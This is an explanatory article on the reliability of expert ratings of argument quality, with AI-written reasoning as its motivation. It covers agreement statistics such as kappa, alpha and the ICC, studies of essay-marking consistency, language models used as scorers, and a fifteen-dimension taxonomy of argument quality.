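# Can experts reliably rate the quality of open-ended reasoning produced by AI systems?

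## What a reliable rating is, and why AI work raises the question

In expert rating, specialists read a text and score how well it argues. They usually use a rubric, a scoring guide that lists the criteria and describes what each score means. Examiners mark essays and funding agencies rank research proposals this way, and researchers have begun to apply the method to arguments that AI systems write.

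Suppose an AI system writes a ten-page argument on whether governments should give harms to people not yet born the same weight as harms to people alive today. Two moral philosophers rate it independently, and one gives it 8 out of 10 while the other gives it 5. There is no answer key to show which rating is more accurate, and whoever commissioned the work still has to decide how much to rely on it.

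The three-point gap could have arisen because the philosophers understood the conclusion differently, because one expects more detail before counting a point as proved, or because one marks everything harshly. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) compared their own first scores for philosophical critiques. Differences in interpretation and in how much detail they thought a critique needs were among the most common causes of large disagreements.

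### Why anyone rates the reasoning

Some of an AI system's work can be checked by its result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Other work addresses questions that offer no such result. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. By this definition, whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a chemical causes cancer is not. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, mathematics can show that a set of requirements for a voting system is inconsistent, but not which of those requirements a fair system ought to meet.

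Cooper and colleagues propose that people can judge arguments on such questions more easily, and with less dispute, than they can judge conclusions. One example is the objection that utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A utilitarian and an opponent can both see that the objection is sensible against an unqualified statement of the theory and nearly irrelevant against a version limited to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues concede that their thesis is hard to justify theoretically, but they point out that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments, even though few of the big debates have ever ended. This is suggestive, but it is much easier to agree on which famous arguments matter than on how well a new ten-page text argues.

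Process-based oversight means supervising an AI system by judging how it reached a result as well as the result itself. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, recommends it for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where outcomes arrive late or never. Engineers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Ought meant direct supervision of the separate steps of a task. Scoring a finished essay is a looser form of the same idea, because the essay may not record how the system reached its conclusion.

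Three qualities recur in rubrics for reasoning, though the wording differs. Cogency means that an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Consideration of alternatives means that the writer addresses rival explanations or positions and gives reasons for preferring one. Calibrated uncertainty means that the writer's confidence fits the evidence. Strictly, calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims made with that confidence prove true, so about 70% of claims made with 70% confidence should be true. A rater with a single essay on a conceptual question has no outcomes to count and can judge only whether the confidence looks right. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested a US intelligence rubric that has a criterion close to each of these three qualities.

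### Agreement, reliability and validity

Raters agree when they give the same text the same score. Their ratings are reliable to the degree that the scores would be the same with another rater or on another occasion. Most reliability statistics compare the raters' inconsistency with the differences among the texts. An inconsistency of one point hardly matters if the texts' scores range from 1 to 10, but it obscures the differences among texts that all score between 6 and 7. Ratings are valid to the degree that they measure what their users want to measure, which here is the quality of the reasoning.

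Two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong. One short argument in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is presented as deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is tempting but mistaken, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. The moral content enters with the second premise. Three experts gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Opus 4, a language model made by Anthropic, gave it 0.9. Two hurried readers who fell for the objection might both give it 0.9 as well, and no one could detect the error from their scores alone.

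Reliability is still the first thing to investigate. Marcoci and colleagues argue that if users apply a standard in different ways, there is no point in asking whether it picks out good reasoning. They add that even consistent scores from groups of raters may not capture the true quality of a text.

### The statistics of agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest measure of reliability. If two raters sort ten arguments into sound and unsound and match on eight, they agree 80% of the time. The figure is misleading when most texts get the same verdict. If two raters each call 5 of 100 arguments unsound, and no argument is called unsound by both, they still agree 90% of the time. But they never agree on which arguments are unsound, and finding those may have been the purpose of the rating.

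Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement two raters would reach by assigning labels at random in their usual proportions. For the 100 arguments, P_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. If each rater had called half of the arguments sound, P_e would be 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

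Not everyone accepts the correction. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators record whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. They attribute the low value to a flaw in kappa and prefer AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and came out at 0.88. Their objection has some merit. Raters may agree on the common label because they recognise that it is correct for most cases, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains that kappa makes no allowance for this. But in Zec and colleagues' data, one evaluator found four community trials, another found six and the third found none. Evaluators who differ that much over the rare category have not shown that they can recognise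 it. For anyone who wants raters to catch bad reasoning, the low kappa is a more useful warning than the high AC1, even though there were so few rare cases that kappa's confidence interval ran from −1 to 1.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In the smallest worked example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Together they used fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two labels drawn at random from those twenty would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which is D_e. They disagreed on four of the ten items, so D_o is 0.4 and alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095. Their agreement was barely above chance, even though they gave the same label to 60% of the items.

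Alpha also works with any number of raters, missing scores and any kind of scale, which makes it popular when some raters haven't scored every item. Its value depends on the choice of scale. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four raters and twelve items, alpha is 0.74 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.85 if near misses count for less.

Correlation shows whether raters put texts in the same order and space them similarly, but not whether one rater is harsher than another. If one rater gives four arguments 4, 5, 6 and 7 and another gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9, their correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give an argument the same score. This doesn't affect the ranking, but if every argument above 6 goes forward, the first rater would pass one argument and the second would pass three.

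The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that is due to real differences between the texts. Suppose the scores for a set of essays have a variance of 10, of which 3 comes from differences between the essays and 7 from raters disagreeing about the same essay. The ICC for a single rater is 3/10, or 0.30. If three raters score every essay, averaging their scores reduces the raters' part to 7/3, or about 2.33, and the ICC for the average is 3 / (3 + 2.33), or 0.56. Both figures describe the same raters and essays, so an ICC means little unless the reader knows whether it is for a single rater or an average.

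Researchers must also decide whether a difference in harshness between raters counts as disagreement. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* distinguishes versions of the ICC by whether raters are assumed to have no systematic bias, biases drawn at random from a larger pool of raters, or fixed biases specific to one panel. For the pair of raters two points apart, the ICC is about 0.45 when it measures absolute agreement and 1 when it measures only consistency.

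### What averaging can and cannot do

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when several raters' scores go into an average. If r is the reliability of one rater and n the number of raters, the reliability R of their average is:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.30, nine raters give a reliability of 2.7 / 3.4 = 0.79 and ten give 3.0 / 3.7 = 0.81, so passing 0.80 takes at least ten raters. The gain from each added rater shrinks quickly, and reaching 0.90 would take twenty-one.

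| Raters averaged | One rater at 0.15 | One rater at 0.30 | One rater at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The same arithmetic applies to ratings of AI output. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of chatbot answers about recovery from a spinal operation, the ICC for overall quality was 0.52 for one rater and 0.77 for the average of three. For relevance, it rose from 0.154 to only 0.353, and by the formula, reaching 0.80 would take twenty-two raters. The verbal labels often attached to such numbers depend on the convention used. The three-rater ICC for clarity in the same study, 0.445, is poor by the study's convention but fair by the older cut-offs that Marcoci and colleagues use, where fair covers 0.40 to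 0.59.

Averaging works because independent errors, such as those of a tired rater or one who misread a paragraph, tend to cancel, so the mean lies closer to the score that a very large panel would give. Errors that all the raters share do not cancel. In the pile of essays, the variance between essays was 3 units. If only 2 of those units reflect the quality of the reasoning, the other might reflect fluent prose, which every rater rewards without noticing and which has nothing to do with how well the essay argues. The ICC cannot separate the two, because fluency raises an essay's score with every rater alike. One rater's reliability is still 0.30, and ten raters still reach 0.81, but the quality of the reasoning accounts for only 2 of the 3.7 units of variance in the ten-rater average, or 54%. A thousand raters would bring the reliability almost to 1, but the share due to reasoning would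 still be no higher than two thirds.

A high ICC therefore shows that raters are responding to a real difference between the texts, but not what that difference is. Similarly, raters trained together on one reading of a rubric will probably agree more often, whether or not that reading is a good one.

### Why figures from different studies do not line up

Since the ICC is a share of variance, it falls when the texts are more alike, even if the raters are just as careful. For example, if removing the weakest essays cuts the variance between essays from 3 to 1 while the variance from raters stays at 7, the single-rater ICC drops from 0.30 to 0.125.

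Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that estimated reliability can fall to zero when only the stronger proposals are included. They were responding to an experiment in which reviewers scored 25 medical research proposals, all already funded, and the estimated reliability was exactly zero. Other writers had cited that result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues analysed 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, covering the whole range of quality, and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they discarded the weaker applications step by step, the estimate for a single reviewer was zero once fewer than about 69% remained.

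The demonstration is somewhat extreme because Erosheva and colleagues selected the best applications using the same scores whose reliability they then computed, which narrows the differences between applications more than selecting on outside evidence would. They also show that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual estimation methods can return exactly zero when the true reliability is higher. Even so, equally good raters can produce a reliability of zero on uniformly strong texts and 0.34 on a mixed set.

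A wide spread of quality has the opposite effect. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, Zhang (2026) had nine health professionals rate sixty answers to office workers' questions about prolonged sitting, twenty each from a specialised chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot and standard educational material. The single-rater ICC for the composite score was very high, at 0.93. But the three sources differed a good deal in average score, while answers from the same source scored almost the same. Within each source the ICC was lower, and Zhang warns against reading the 0.93 as strong agreement on individual answers. Someone could rely on the overall figure when choosing between two AI systems, but would need the ICC for a single system when choosing the best of its twenty answers.

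## Essay examiners: from free marking to trained scoring

Researchers have measured disagreement between essay examiners since the early twentieth century. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) reports one of the best-known experiments, from the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. In it, 53 readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They graded without common standards, because the aim was to show how their opinions differed and why.

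The 53 readers could choose from nine grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% of papers received at least seven. These figures make the disagreement look worse than it was, because with so many readers a few unusual grades are enough to fill most of the scale. *Docimologie critique* (Leclercq, Nicaise and Demeuse, 2004) describes a French case in which 76 teachers marked the same composition. The marks ran from 0 or 1 up to 12 or 13, but 54 of the 76 lay between 4 and 7.

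The median correlation between readers, a low 0.31, is more informative. By the Spearman–Brown formula, nine such readers would be needed for their average grade to reach a reliability of 0.80, and the average of all 53 would reach about 0.96. The readers' judgments therefore had something in common, but a single grade was a poor measure of it. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability in grades to random error or individual readers' preferences.

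They then used factor analysis to look for patterns in the rest. This method usually groups test questions that people tend to get right or wrong together, but here it grouped readers whose grades rose and fell together into five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the corresponding factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools did not simply follow the professions.

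### How examination boards control marking

Examination boards now begin with a rubric. Diederich produced an influential one in 1966. Raters scored each essay on eight criteria, using a five-point scale for each, then weighted the scores and added them up. Researchers used the rubric for more than two decades.

A phrase such as "well organised" doesn't define a standard by itself, so boards also give examiners anchor essays, which are sample answers with agreed marks. Without a fixed reference, examiners tend to judge an essay against the others around it. Leclercq and colleagues report an experiment by Gjorgjevski, who placed three essays graded 3 out of 5 among twelve better essays, and three among twelve weaker ones. Their average grade fell to 2.4 among the better essays and rose to 3.87 among the weaker ones. Comparative judgement, in which raters choose the better of two texts, uses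 such comparisons instead of trying to suppress them.

*Marking consistency studies*, by Holmes, Morin and colleagues, repeated the usual training sequence in an experiment for Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Examiners reviewed any available practice scripts and then marked a set of standardisation scripts. The principal examiner, who is in charge of marking a paper, compared their marks with the agreed ones, discussed differences where necessary, and let them start marking only when satisfied.

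Once marking is under way, English boards rely mostly on seeding, according to Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's *Marking consistency metrics*. Roughly one in twenty of the answers an examiner receives already has a "definitive" mark from senior examiners, but the examiner doesn't know which ones. If the examiner's mark falls outside a set tolerance, the board may give guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. An examiner's average difference from the definitive marks shows whether they are harsh or lenient, and the spread of the differences shows how erratic they are.

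For longer answers, some boards also have two examiners mark a random sample independently. In one system, the second examiner is always senior, and the senior examiner's mark is final. In another, the candidate gets the higher of the two marks unless they differ by more than the tolerance. Many testing programmes settle larger differences by adjudication, in which another reader decides the score.

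### How much trained examiners agree

Rhead and colleagues collected some published agreement rates. In one test of written English, raters gave an essay exactly the definitive mark 65–75% of the time. Another study, with a six-level scale, found exact agreement of 59–63%. The studies that counted agreement within one mark found rates of 87–98%. Like any percent agreement, these rates can look high simply because most essays get similar scores.

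Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but also penalises large differences more than small ones. One can write it as:

κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is the mean squared difference expected if the two raters' scores were paired at random. Suppose two raters score 100 essays from 1 to 6, agree exactly on 60 and differ by one point on the other 40. The observed mean squared difference is 0.40. If both raters' scores have the same average and a variance of 1, the chance figure is 2, so κ_w is 1 − 0.40 / 2 = 0.80. If ten of the 40 disagreements were two points wide, the observed figure would rise to (30 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 0.70 and κ_w would drop to 0.65, even though exact agreement would still be 60%. Like the ICC, κ_w also depends on which essays are scored. If the variance of each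 rater's scores were 0.5 instead of 1, the original pattern of agreement would give a κ_w of only 0.60.

Examiners agree much more in some subjects than in others. For each of 23 exam papers, Holmes and colleagues had up to eight examiners, including the principal examiner where possible, mark the same 100 scripts. The table covers the papers that also had live seeding data. It shows the standard deviation of the differences from the principal examiner's mark, as a percentage of the maximum mark. English pupils usually take GCSE exams at 16, AS levels at 17 and A levels at 18.

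| Subject | Experiment | Live marking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics GCSE | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Biology GCSE | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| English language GCSE | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Economics A level | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| English literature GCSE | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| English literature AS | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| History AS | 14.8% | 11.2% |

On a history paper worth 50 marks, 14.8% is over seven marks. Holmes and colleagues think the experiment probably overstates the variation a little, because nothing depended on the marks and the random sample included scripts that were hard to mark. Figures from live marking probably understate it, because boards choose fairly unambiguous answers as seeds. But the experimental figures leave out examiners whose marking the principal examiner rated as problematic. This excluded 21 of the 91 examiners recruited for English language and literature, all of whom had marked the same papers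 in the real examination, and none of the 24 for mathematics.

These differences affect grades. Rhead and colleagues estimated the probability that a candidate receives the grade that the definitive marks would give. It ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. The gap between subjects is partly due to the grade boundaries, because the same marking error changes more grades when the boundaries are close together. Rhead and colleagues also point out that an answer may deserve more than one legitimate mark, but their data contain only one per answer.

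Ofqual's data don't cover philosophy, but Laugier and Weinberg included it in their 1930s study of marking in the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving examination. Leclercq and colleagues report the study's estimates of how many markers each subject would need for a reliability of 0.99, and the percentage of scripts on which six markers did not all agree whether the candidate should pass. The middle column shows the reliability of one marker, calculated from the number of markers needed using the Spearman–Brown formula.

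| Subject | Markers needed for 0.99 | One marker's reliability | Split verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13 | 0.88 | 36% |
| Physics | 16 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Latin translation | 19 | 0.84 | 50% |
| English | 28 | 0.78 | 47% |
| French composition | 78 | 0.56 | 70% |
| Philosophy essay | 127 | 0.44 | 81% |

The figure of 127 markers is so high partly because 0.99 is an extreme target. A reliability of 0.80 would take six markers in philosophy and one in mathematics. But marking was least reliable in philosophy, which is the closest of the six subjects to the conceptual questions that experts now rate in AI work.

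### Rater, topic and occasion

An essay might get a low mark because the rater is harsh, the topic didn't suit the writer, or the rater was tired that day. Generalizability theory extends the ICC by estimating how much variance comes from each of these sources and from combinations of them. Researchers can then use the estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters, topics or occasions.

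In the simplest design, several raters each mark the same scripts once. The variance in their marks has three parts: real differences between the scripts, consistent differences in harshness between raters, and a remainder that includes disagreements over how the scripts rank and momentary lapses by raters.

Suchaut (2008), in *La loterie des notes au bac*, had 66 teachers in two French regions mark baccalauréat scripts in economics and social sciences out of 20. Each teacher marked three scripts, with a different set in each region. One script that had earned 9 in the real examination now received marks from 5 to 16. Suchaut's published analysis of variance is enough to calculate the three parts:

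| Source of variance | First region (34 teachers) | Second region (32 teachers) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scripts | 42% | 62% |
| Consistent harshness | 0% | 7% |
| Remainder | 58% | 31% |

The first row is very rough because there were only three scripts per region, which Suchaut chose to include one good and two average ones. The share for harshness is small, so monitoring severity would remove only a small part of the disagreement in data like these. For example, one teacher gave the second script 5 and the third 17, while another gave them 14 and 9. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of marks would not have made their marks agree. Severity can matter more elsewhere, as on one AS history paper in Holmes and colleagues' experiment, where the examiners' marks were on average 11% of the maximum above the principal examiner's.

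Isolating the effect of the occasion requires the same people to mark the same scripts again. Leclercq and colleagues cite a 1935 study by Hartog and Rhodes, in which 14 historians re-marked 15 essays after 12 to 19 months, with all traces of the first marking removed. The overall verdict changed in 92 of the 210 cases. The study long predates seeding and modern standardisation, but it shows that some disagreement between two examiners may be no greater than the disagreement between one examiner's own marks on two occasions.

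Neither study had the same people write on several topics, so neither could measure the effect of the topic, but the theory shows why it matters. Suppose scores on single essays have a variance of 10, of which 3 comes from lasting differences in the writers' ability, 3 from different writers doing better on different topics, and 4 from differences between readings of the same essay. Ten raters reading one essay per writer would measure ability with a reliability of 3 / (3 + 3 + 4/10), or 0.47. Two raters reading each of five essays on different topics would raise that to 3 / (3 + 3/5 + 4/10), or 0.75, with the same number of readings per writer. Adding raters can help establish how good a particular essay is, but not how well its writer would argue about another topic.

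Examinations in England already benefit from some averaging of this kind, because a qualification usually combines several papers. Boards also often split the questions in one script among different examiners. In Holmes and colleagues' simulations, splitting scripts reduced the spread of marking differences by about 15% in English language but only 2% in mathematics.

### Whether rubrics sharpen judgement or narrow it

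A rubric can raise agreement by helping raters notice things they would otherwise miss, or by making them all give the same weight to the same features. In the second case, a reader from the "ideas" school and a reader from the "mechanics" school would agree more often without either becoming better at recognising a good essay.

Critics of writing assessment suspect the second. Haswell recounts that Bob Broad charged that the 1961 study "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing, and Haswell once made a similar criticism. A rubric for argumentative essays may reward the presence of a claim, some evidence and a counterargument, whether or not the evidence supports the claim. Raters can easily agree on whether those parts are present, and even more easily on length and correct grammar.

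Separate criteria don't solve this if a rater's general impression affects every score, which is called the halo effect. In a 1969 experiment by Weiss, described by Leclercq and colleagues, two groups of 46 primary teachers marked the same two typed compositions for spelling, style, content and overall quality. Weiss told one group that the first was by an average pupil who liked comics and the second by a gifted child whose father was a newspaper editor, and swapped the descriptions for the other group. The supposedly gifted child got higher marks on all four. Even for spelling, 16% of teachers gave one composition the top grade when they thought its author was gifted, and none did when they thought the author was average. Four scores that move together contain much less information than four independent ones, even if raters agree on them.

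One reply to the critics comes from Haswell, who now thinks Diederich has been treated unfairly. On his reading, Diederich meant the scale as a common vocabulary to help teachers resolve their differences, not as a way to give each paper a single score. It was also meant to replace the "blur" of general impressions. Another reply is that, in fairness, a candidate's grade shouldn't depend on the examiner's school of thought. Ofqual also defends the results, describing marking in England as generally good and comparable to that in other countries.

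Raters also agreed on a good deal before anyone gave them a rubric. Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement on general merit. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had already found one large common factor among 20 readers of 38 essays, along with three weak ones that might have been due to chance. However, Thompson notes in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* that although English teachers can agree consistently when they sort papers quickly by general impression, nobody knows which qualities they are responding to.

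The subject figures count against the strongest version of the criticism, that mark schemes have reduced essay marking to checking for a few obvious features. If they had, examiners in history and literature would probably agree far more than they do. Examiners still seem to be exercising judgement, and disagreeing. Experience helps only slightly. In Holmes and colleagues' experiment, team leaders differed from the principal examiner by an average of 6.6% of the maximum mark, and ordinary examiners by 7.4%. Mark schemes could still have narrowed what examiners look for to a lesser degree. Detecting that would require changing the reasoning in an essay while keeping its length, structure and grammar the same, then checking whether trained raters changed their scores.

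### Language models as essay scorers

Automated essay scoring uses software to predict the score a human rater would give. Studies of language models in this role usually report quadratic weighted kappa, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of such research. The synthesis also warns that human ratings are an imperfect benchmark because raters disagree with each other.

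A program can agree with a human reader better than another human does simply because its scores contain no random error. In 1961, the scores of a typical pair of human readers correlated at 0.31. A program that always gave the average score of a huge panel of such readers would correlate with any one of them at about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. But it would also reproduce every bias that the panel shares, and a program that tracked the quality of reasoning better than the panel did could show lower agreement and look worse.

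*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so results from one setting may not carry over to another. Other recent work tries to improve the scoring. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) scores argumentative essays on separate traits, and *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) combines several language models to score students' critical reasoning about online material. As with a panel of human raters, combining models won't remove the errors they share.

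*Evaluating the Reliability of Human–AI Collaborative Scoring of Written Arguments* (Takahashi, Onuorah and colleagues, 2025) addresses the criticism that automated scoring checks for the parts of an argument but ignores how they fit together. In the framework it uses, each statement in an essay supports or attacks another by bearing on either whether it is true (its acceptability) or whether it matters to the issue (its relevance). A rater would score each statement for both qualities and multiply the scores, so a true but irrelevant point would score close to zero. Computational researchers have since divided argument quality much more finely.

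Takahashi and colleagues tested only the first stage, in which a model identifies how two statements are related. Trained annotators labelled 200 pairs of statements from 25 essays by ten- and eleven-year-olds about whether a boy should report a classmate for cheating in a model-car race. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled the same pairs. The researchers measured its success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. With brief instructions, F1 was 0.76 for statements supporting another statement's acceptability, 0.42 for objections to acceptability and 0.08 for support of relevance. With fuller definitions and examples, the scores rose to 0.95, 0.74 and 0.72.

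The researchers wrote the fuller instructions to address confusions the model had shown, so some of the gain may not carry over to other essays. They also acknowledge that disagreements among the annotators may have affected the labels. The essays contained almost no objections that a point was true but irrelevant, so the study could not test whether the model recognises them.

One of the remaining mistakes involved the claim that Thomas, the boy who cheated, "never did any of the hard work" on his car. A pupil had added that Thomas painted and decorated it. The annotators counted this as support, since painting is the easy part. GPT-4o labelled it an objection, apparently because it took "never" and "any" to rule out work of any kind.

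## A fifteen-part taxonomy of argument quality

The framework that Takahashi and colleagues used gives each statement two scores, for acceptability and relevance. A widely used scheme in computational argumentation, the field that builds software to find, assess and generate arguments, has fifteen scores. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and combined their criteria into one taxonomy, made up of overall quality, three main dimensions and eleven sub-dimensions.

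### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Cogency is the logical dimension. Informal logicians such as Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair ask that an argument's premises be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. This is a looser standard than soundness in formal logic, which requires true premises and a conclusion that must follow from them. They use the looser standard because few everyday arguments are sound and it is often unclear whether a premise is true.

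Effectiveness, the rhetorical dimension, means that the argument persuades its audience. Aristotle named three means of persuasion: the reasoning, the speaker's credibility and the audience's emotions. Wachsmuth and colleagues put the reasoning under cogency and the other two under effectiveness. Effectiveness also includes the clarity, appropriateness and arrangement of the language, which they take from Aristotle too.

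Reasonableness, the dialectical dimension, means that the argument helps to resolve a disagreement in a way the audience can accept. It comes mainly from pragma-dialectics, a theory by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst that sets out rules for critical discussion. A strict standard would require a writer to answer every objection, but there could be infinitely many. Wachsmuth and colleagues adopt a weaker requirement from the logician Edward Damer, that a writer answer only the objections they can anticipate.

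One of the paper's examples is a short argument against the death penalty: everyone has an inalienable right to life, even murderers, and executing someone violates that right. The table applies the eleven sub-dimensions to this argument. "Local" sub-dimensions concern the argument by itself, and "global" ones concern its place in the wider debate.

| Sub-dimension | Requirement | The death-penalty argument |
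|---|---|---|
| *Cogency* | | |
| Local acceptability | The premises are rational to believe | Depends on whether the reader thinks murderers keep their right to life |
| Local relevance | The premises bear on the conclusion | Yes: violating a right counts against a punishment |
| Local sufficiency | The premises give enough support | Yes, if nothing can override an inalienable right |
| *Effectiveness* | | |
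| Credibility | The author seems worth believing | Little to go on |
| Emotional appeal | The emotions raised make the audience more open | Almost none |
| Clarity | The language is correct, unambiguous and to the point | Clear, though the conclusion is unstated |
| Appropriateness | The style suits the issue | Sober language for a grave subject |
| Arrangement | The parts come in the right order | The right comes first, then its violation |
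| *Reasonableness* | | |
| Global acceptability | The audience accepts the argument's use and wording | Probably, even among opponents |
| Global relevance | It helps to settle the issue | Yes, though some readers may think other points matter more |
| Global sufficiency | It rebuts foreseeable counterarguments | Barely: it denies that murderers lose the right but doesn't say why, and ignores deterrence |

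Two careful readers could disagree about the first row because of their moral views, without either having misread anything.

### How far three experts agreed

In a pilot, seven of the paper's authors used simple guidelines to rate 20 online comments on all fifteen dimensions. Alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results, revised the guidelines considerably and selected three of the seven for the main study. Wachsmuth and colleagues say they chose the three by availability. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, give a different reason, that the three had agreed well in the pilot. Choosing them for that reason would somewhat inflate the agreement found in the main study.

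The three experts then rated 320 arguments from online debate portals, ten for each side of 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, had already ranked these arguments by how convincing they were. For each side, the researchers took the top five and sampled five more from the lower ranks. This gave a wide range of quality, which usually makes it easier for raters to agree. The experts scored every dimension as 1 (low), 2 or 3 (high). The results cover the 304 texts that all three experts considered arguments. The collection is called the Dagstuhl-15512 corpus, after the seminar where the research began.

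Wachsmuth and colleagues published alpha only for the two experts who agreed most on each dimension. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues later calculated it for all three experts.

| Dimension | Alpha, best pair | Alpha, all three | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
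| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Credibility | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Arrangement | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Global acceptability | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
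| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | – |

The three experts agreed most on reasonableness and overall quality, and least on appropriateness and global sufficiency. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, we would need to average the scores of six such experts to reach a reliability of 0.80 for overall quality, seven for cogency and twenty for global sufficiency.

Wachsmuth and colleagues defend the corpus by pointing out that at least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if three people each picked 1, 2 or 3 at random, at least two would match 78% of the time. The 98% is for global sufficiency, where only one text had a majority score of 3. When three raters use only two of the scores, at least two raters have to agree.

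Global sufficiency is also the dimension that comes closest to measuring whether a writer has considered alternatives. Very few of the texts contained rebuttals, and the majority score was 1 for 231 of the 304, so there was little variation for the experts to agree about. The low alpha therefore doesn't show that experts can't judge rebuttals, and it might be much higher for texts that regularly discuss objections.

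### Whether raters can tell the dimensions apart

In the experts' scores, cogency correlated with effectiveness at 0.81 and with reasonableness at 0.78, even though an argument can in principle be logical without persuading anyone, or the reverse. Wachsmuth and colleagues take the pattern of correlations as support for the taxonomy, since in theory cogency contributes to the other two main dimensions.

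But each of these correlations is between scores by the same expert, averaged over the three experts. An expert's cogency score therefore predicted the same expert's effectiveness score well, but predicted another expert's cogency score poorly, with an alpha of only 0.38. Unlike a correlation, alpha also falls when one expert is harsher than another, but the gap between the two figures is large. If the experts had been measuring separate qualities accurately, two experts' cogency scores should have matched better than a cogency score and an effectiveness score. A halo effect would explain the pattern. Another explanation is that the qualities really do go together and each expert applied a personal standard to all of them.

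For example, one expert scored a text in favour of banning plastic water bottles lower than another expert did on 13 of the 15 dimensions. The three experts gave it 3, 1 and 2 for effectiveness.

The experts did separate some qualities. Their ratings of appropriateness and local sufficiency correlated at only 0.23, and their ratings of clarity and emotional appeal at 0.14. They distinguished good style from good support much better than they distinguished the three main dimensions from one another.

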